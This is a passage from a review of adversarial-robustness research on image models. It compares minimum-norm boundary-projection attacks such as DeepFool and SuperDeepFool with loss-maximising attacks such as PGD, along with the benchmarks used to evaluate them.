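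The most direct evidence comes from networks trained on the output of minimum-norm attacks. Rony and colleagues trained one on DDN's examples, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later trained one on SuperDeepFool's. The second group trained a wide residual network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes through the data, then on SuperDeepFool's examples for another 60. They allowed SuperDeepFool at most six iterations per image and limited the perturbations to an l2 norm of 2.6.

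A minimum-norm attack stops near the decision boundary, so this limit affects only images that are more than 2.6 away from the boundary. For those images, the smallest perturbation that crosses it could make the correct label doubtful even to a person.

The network trained with SuperDeepFool classified 90.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.0% for the one trained with DDN. The table gives the median l2 perturbation that each of five attacks needed, so higher numbers mean a more robust network.

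| Attack used in the test | Trained with DDN | Trained with SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| FAB | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| FMN | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| ALMA | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.73 | 1.01 |

The boundary was about 42% further away after training with SuperDeepFool, going by the lowest median for each network. FMN showed no difference, but its perturbations were so much longer than those of the other attacks that it evidently missed the nearest part of the boundary on both networks.

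Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of the network trained with SuperDeepFool was 8.4 points higher at an l-infinity limit of 8/255, but only 0.6 points higher at an l2 limit of 0.5. The second gain looks too small for a 42% difference in distance to the boundary. This is probably because most images are more than 0.5 from the boundary on both networks, so a test at 0.5 misses much of the improvement. An l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an l2 length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, which covers the range where the median distances differ.

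These results show that adversarial training can work without a loss-maximising step. They are weaker evidence that minimum-norm training is better, because the comparison includes only one network of each kind and no PGD-trained network on the same schedule. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues chose the DDN-trained network because it had already been shown to be more robust than a PGD-trained one. Training the same network with PGD and with SuperDeepFool, using equal numbers of gradient computations, would be a fairer test.

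Speed may explain the preference for PGD better than the formula does. Training runs the attack on every image in every pass through the data, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues rule out Carlini and Wagner's attack, which used up to 90,000 gradient computations per image in their tests. Training with PGD commonly uses 20 or fewer. But DeepFool has been fast enough for training since 2015, so speed can't be the whole explanation either.

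### Benchmarks with a single limit

*RobustBench* (2020) set up public leaderboards that use AutoAttack to rank defences at a fixed ε. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ε is 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. A developer who wants to rank highly needs a network that resists attack at that ε, and has less reason to measure how far each image is from the decision boundary. This probably encouraged the use of fixed-budget attacks. However, the format doesn't require them, since a minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at any ε, and AutoAttack itself includes one, FAB.

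Testing at only one limit is also older than RobustBench. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at only one value of ε and five at a few. Only five covered the range thoroughly, and three of those studied randomised smoothing, a defence that produces a guaranteed distance for each image anyway. Risse and colleagues believe the habit persists because researchers are unaware of its drawbacks, and they know of no published reasons for the usual limits.

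Other benchmarks have used a range of limits. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plotted accuracy against ε, reported median distances and included DeepFool. According to *Auto-ART*, MultiRobustBench tests 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. RobustBench therefore probably reinforced an existing preference more than it created one.

RobustBench's rules for admitting models may matter as much as its limits. It restricts defences that make standard attacks fail without improving robustness, such as those that rely on zero gradients or randomness. Its developers argue that reliable results matter more than openness to every defence, which seems right for a leaderboard. But FAB added most to AutoAttack on defences with poor original evaluations, and almost nothing on many others. A collection that excludes models with misleading gradients will therefore make a second kind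 of attack, such as FAB, look less useful than it is for testing new defences.

The choice of norm may also have had an influence, but probably a small one. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* notes that many studies use l-infinity because it allows the widest range of perturbations for the same ε, while DeepFool and SuperDeepFool are primarily l2 attacks. But researchers have hardly neglected l2, since AttackBench includes 42 implementations of l2 attacks and 33 of l-infinity ones. FAB also performed well under l-infinity on models with sound gradients.

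### Outputs without a class boundary

A loss-maximising attack needs only a number that measures how wrong the output is. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses one formula for models that produce labels, boxes around objects or text. An untargeted attack maximises the distance between the new output and the original one, and a targeted attack minimises the distance to an output the attacker has chosen. Only the distance function changes between tasks.

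Boundary projection is harder to adapt to segmentation than loss maximisation is. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so a 500 by 500 pixel image has 250,000 labels, each with its own decision boundary. A loss-maximising attacker can average the pixels' losses and run PGD without further changes. A minimum-norm attacker first has to decide what share of the labels must change, then find one perturbation that crosses enough of the boundaries at once.

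Image encoders output a list of features and have no labels. Petrov and Kwiatkowska study them because developers build private classifiers on top of public encoders. An attacker who has only the encoder can alter a picture of a cat so that its features nearly match those of a dog picture, and the private classifier may then label the cat as a dog. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's versions of FGSM and PGD work without knowledge of the classifier's boundaries.

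Without a boundary, they too have no clear way to tell when an attack has succeeded. They therefore count an attack on image x as successful against another image x′ if the altered image's features are closer to those of x′ than to those of x. They define the breakaway risk as the probability that this happens for a random pair of images and the worst perturbation of x.

This test defines a new boundary, which a geometry-based attack could use. Write f for the encoder and x̂ for the altered image. The boundary is where

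g(x̂) = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖² − ‖f(x̂) − f(x′)‖² = 0

DeepFool's step needs only the value of g and its gradient, so the attack could target this surface as it does a class boundary. A loss is therefore not the only way to handle such outputs, though it is certainly more convenient. Convenience on other tasks can't explain why researchers prefer PGD for image classifiers, which have class boundaries and account for most of the research.

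### Simplicity, cost and DeepFool's reputation

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* attributes the dominance of gradient-based attacks to "efficiency and simplicity". The remark comes from a literature review and is not supported by data, but the part about simplicity is convincing. PGD uses the same loss that training computes, and one backward pass gives the gradient of that loss regardless of the number of classes. DeepFool needs the gradients of separate logit gaps, each of which normally takes its own backward pass. PGD also runs for a set number of steps, so the amount of computation is known in advance.

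Efficiency is a less convincing reason to prefer PGD to DeepFool. The PGD evaluation in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* used 20 steps and three restarts, or about 60 gradient computations for an image that resists every run. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed 14 gradient computations and SuperDeepFool needed 25. DeepFool was also one of the faster attacks in AttackBench. Under l2 on CIFAR-10, the Foolbox version took 21 seconds, while DDN took 278. However, DeepFool's speed depends on the implementation. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox took 318 seconds and made about five times as many backward passes as Foolbox's.

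Researchers use FGSM and PGD more than Carlini and Wagner's attack partly because these two methods need less computation. This also explains why researchers still use FGSM, which needs a single gradient. Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers still use and improve FGSM even though they dispute the linear account of neural networks that led to it.

DeepFool's weak results may have discouraged work on boundary projection, but this is speculation, and the dates don't fit well. PGD became the standard attack after 2017, while AttackBench, which ranked DeepFool near the bottom, appeared in 2024. Earlier evidence was mixed. In 2018, DeepFool found smaller perturbations than DDN on ImageNet but larger ones on MNIST. Researchers also kept improving the method, first with FAB and then with SuperDeepFool. Poor results better explain why a careful evaluation today would leave out DeepFool itself.

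### Costs and merits of the concentration

The clearest drawback of this concentration is in sparse attacks, which change only a few values. AutoAttack has no l0 version, and Scionis and colleagues note that existing benchmarks do not cover robustness to sparse perturbations. Fixed-budget methods are also weak at finding these perturbations. In AttackBench, the l0 version of PGD scored 66.7% on CIFAR-10 and 39.2% on ImageNet, while the minimum-norm attack sigma-zero scored 98.4% and 99.8%. These results support more work on minimum-norm attacks, but not on boundary projection in particular, because sigma-zero follows the gradient of a loss.

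Testing at a single ε can also distort training. Risse and colleagues plotted robustness curves for networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with an l-infinity limit of 0.1. Both curves changed slope near 0.1, a possible sign that training had moved the decision boundary only just past the limit. A developer who tested only at 0.1 would not notice this. The networks were trained with maximum-margin regularisation as well as adversarial training, so rewarding large margins doesn't necessarily prevent the problem.

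A narrow choice of attacks can hide a defence's weaknesses too, as it did with the diverse ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues broke. If independent tests confirm SuperDeepFool's results, researchers have been using several times more computation than necessary to measure l2 distances.

The argument that researchers favour loss-maximising attacks on merit is strongest for l-infinity, where versions of APGD led AttackBench on CIFAR-10 even though the benchmark scores attacks on finding small perturbations. Loss-maximising attacks are also easier to adapt to a particular defence, as Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues did, because a new loss is usually easier to write than a new projection. An attacker who can't query the target also has a reason to use the full perturbation budget, because larger perturbations transfer better.

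FMN and APGD-min follow the gradient of a loss, but they also use the distance formula from boundary projection, the most useful part of that method. The formula gives a quick estimate of the distance to the boundary, without the attack relying on a flat approximation at every step.
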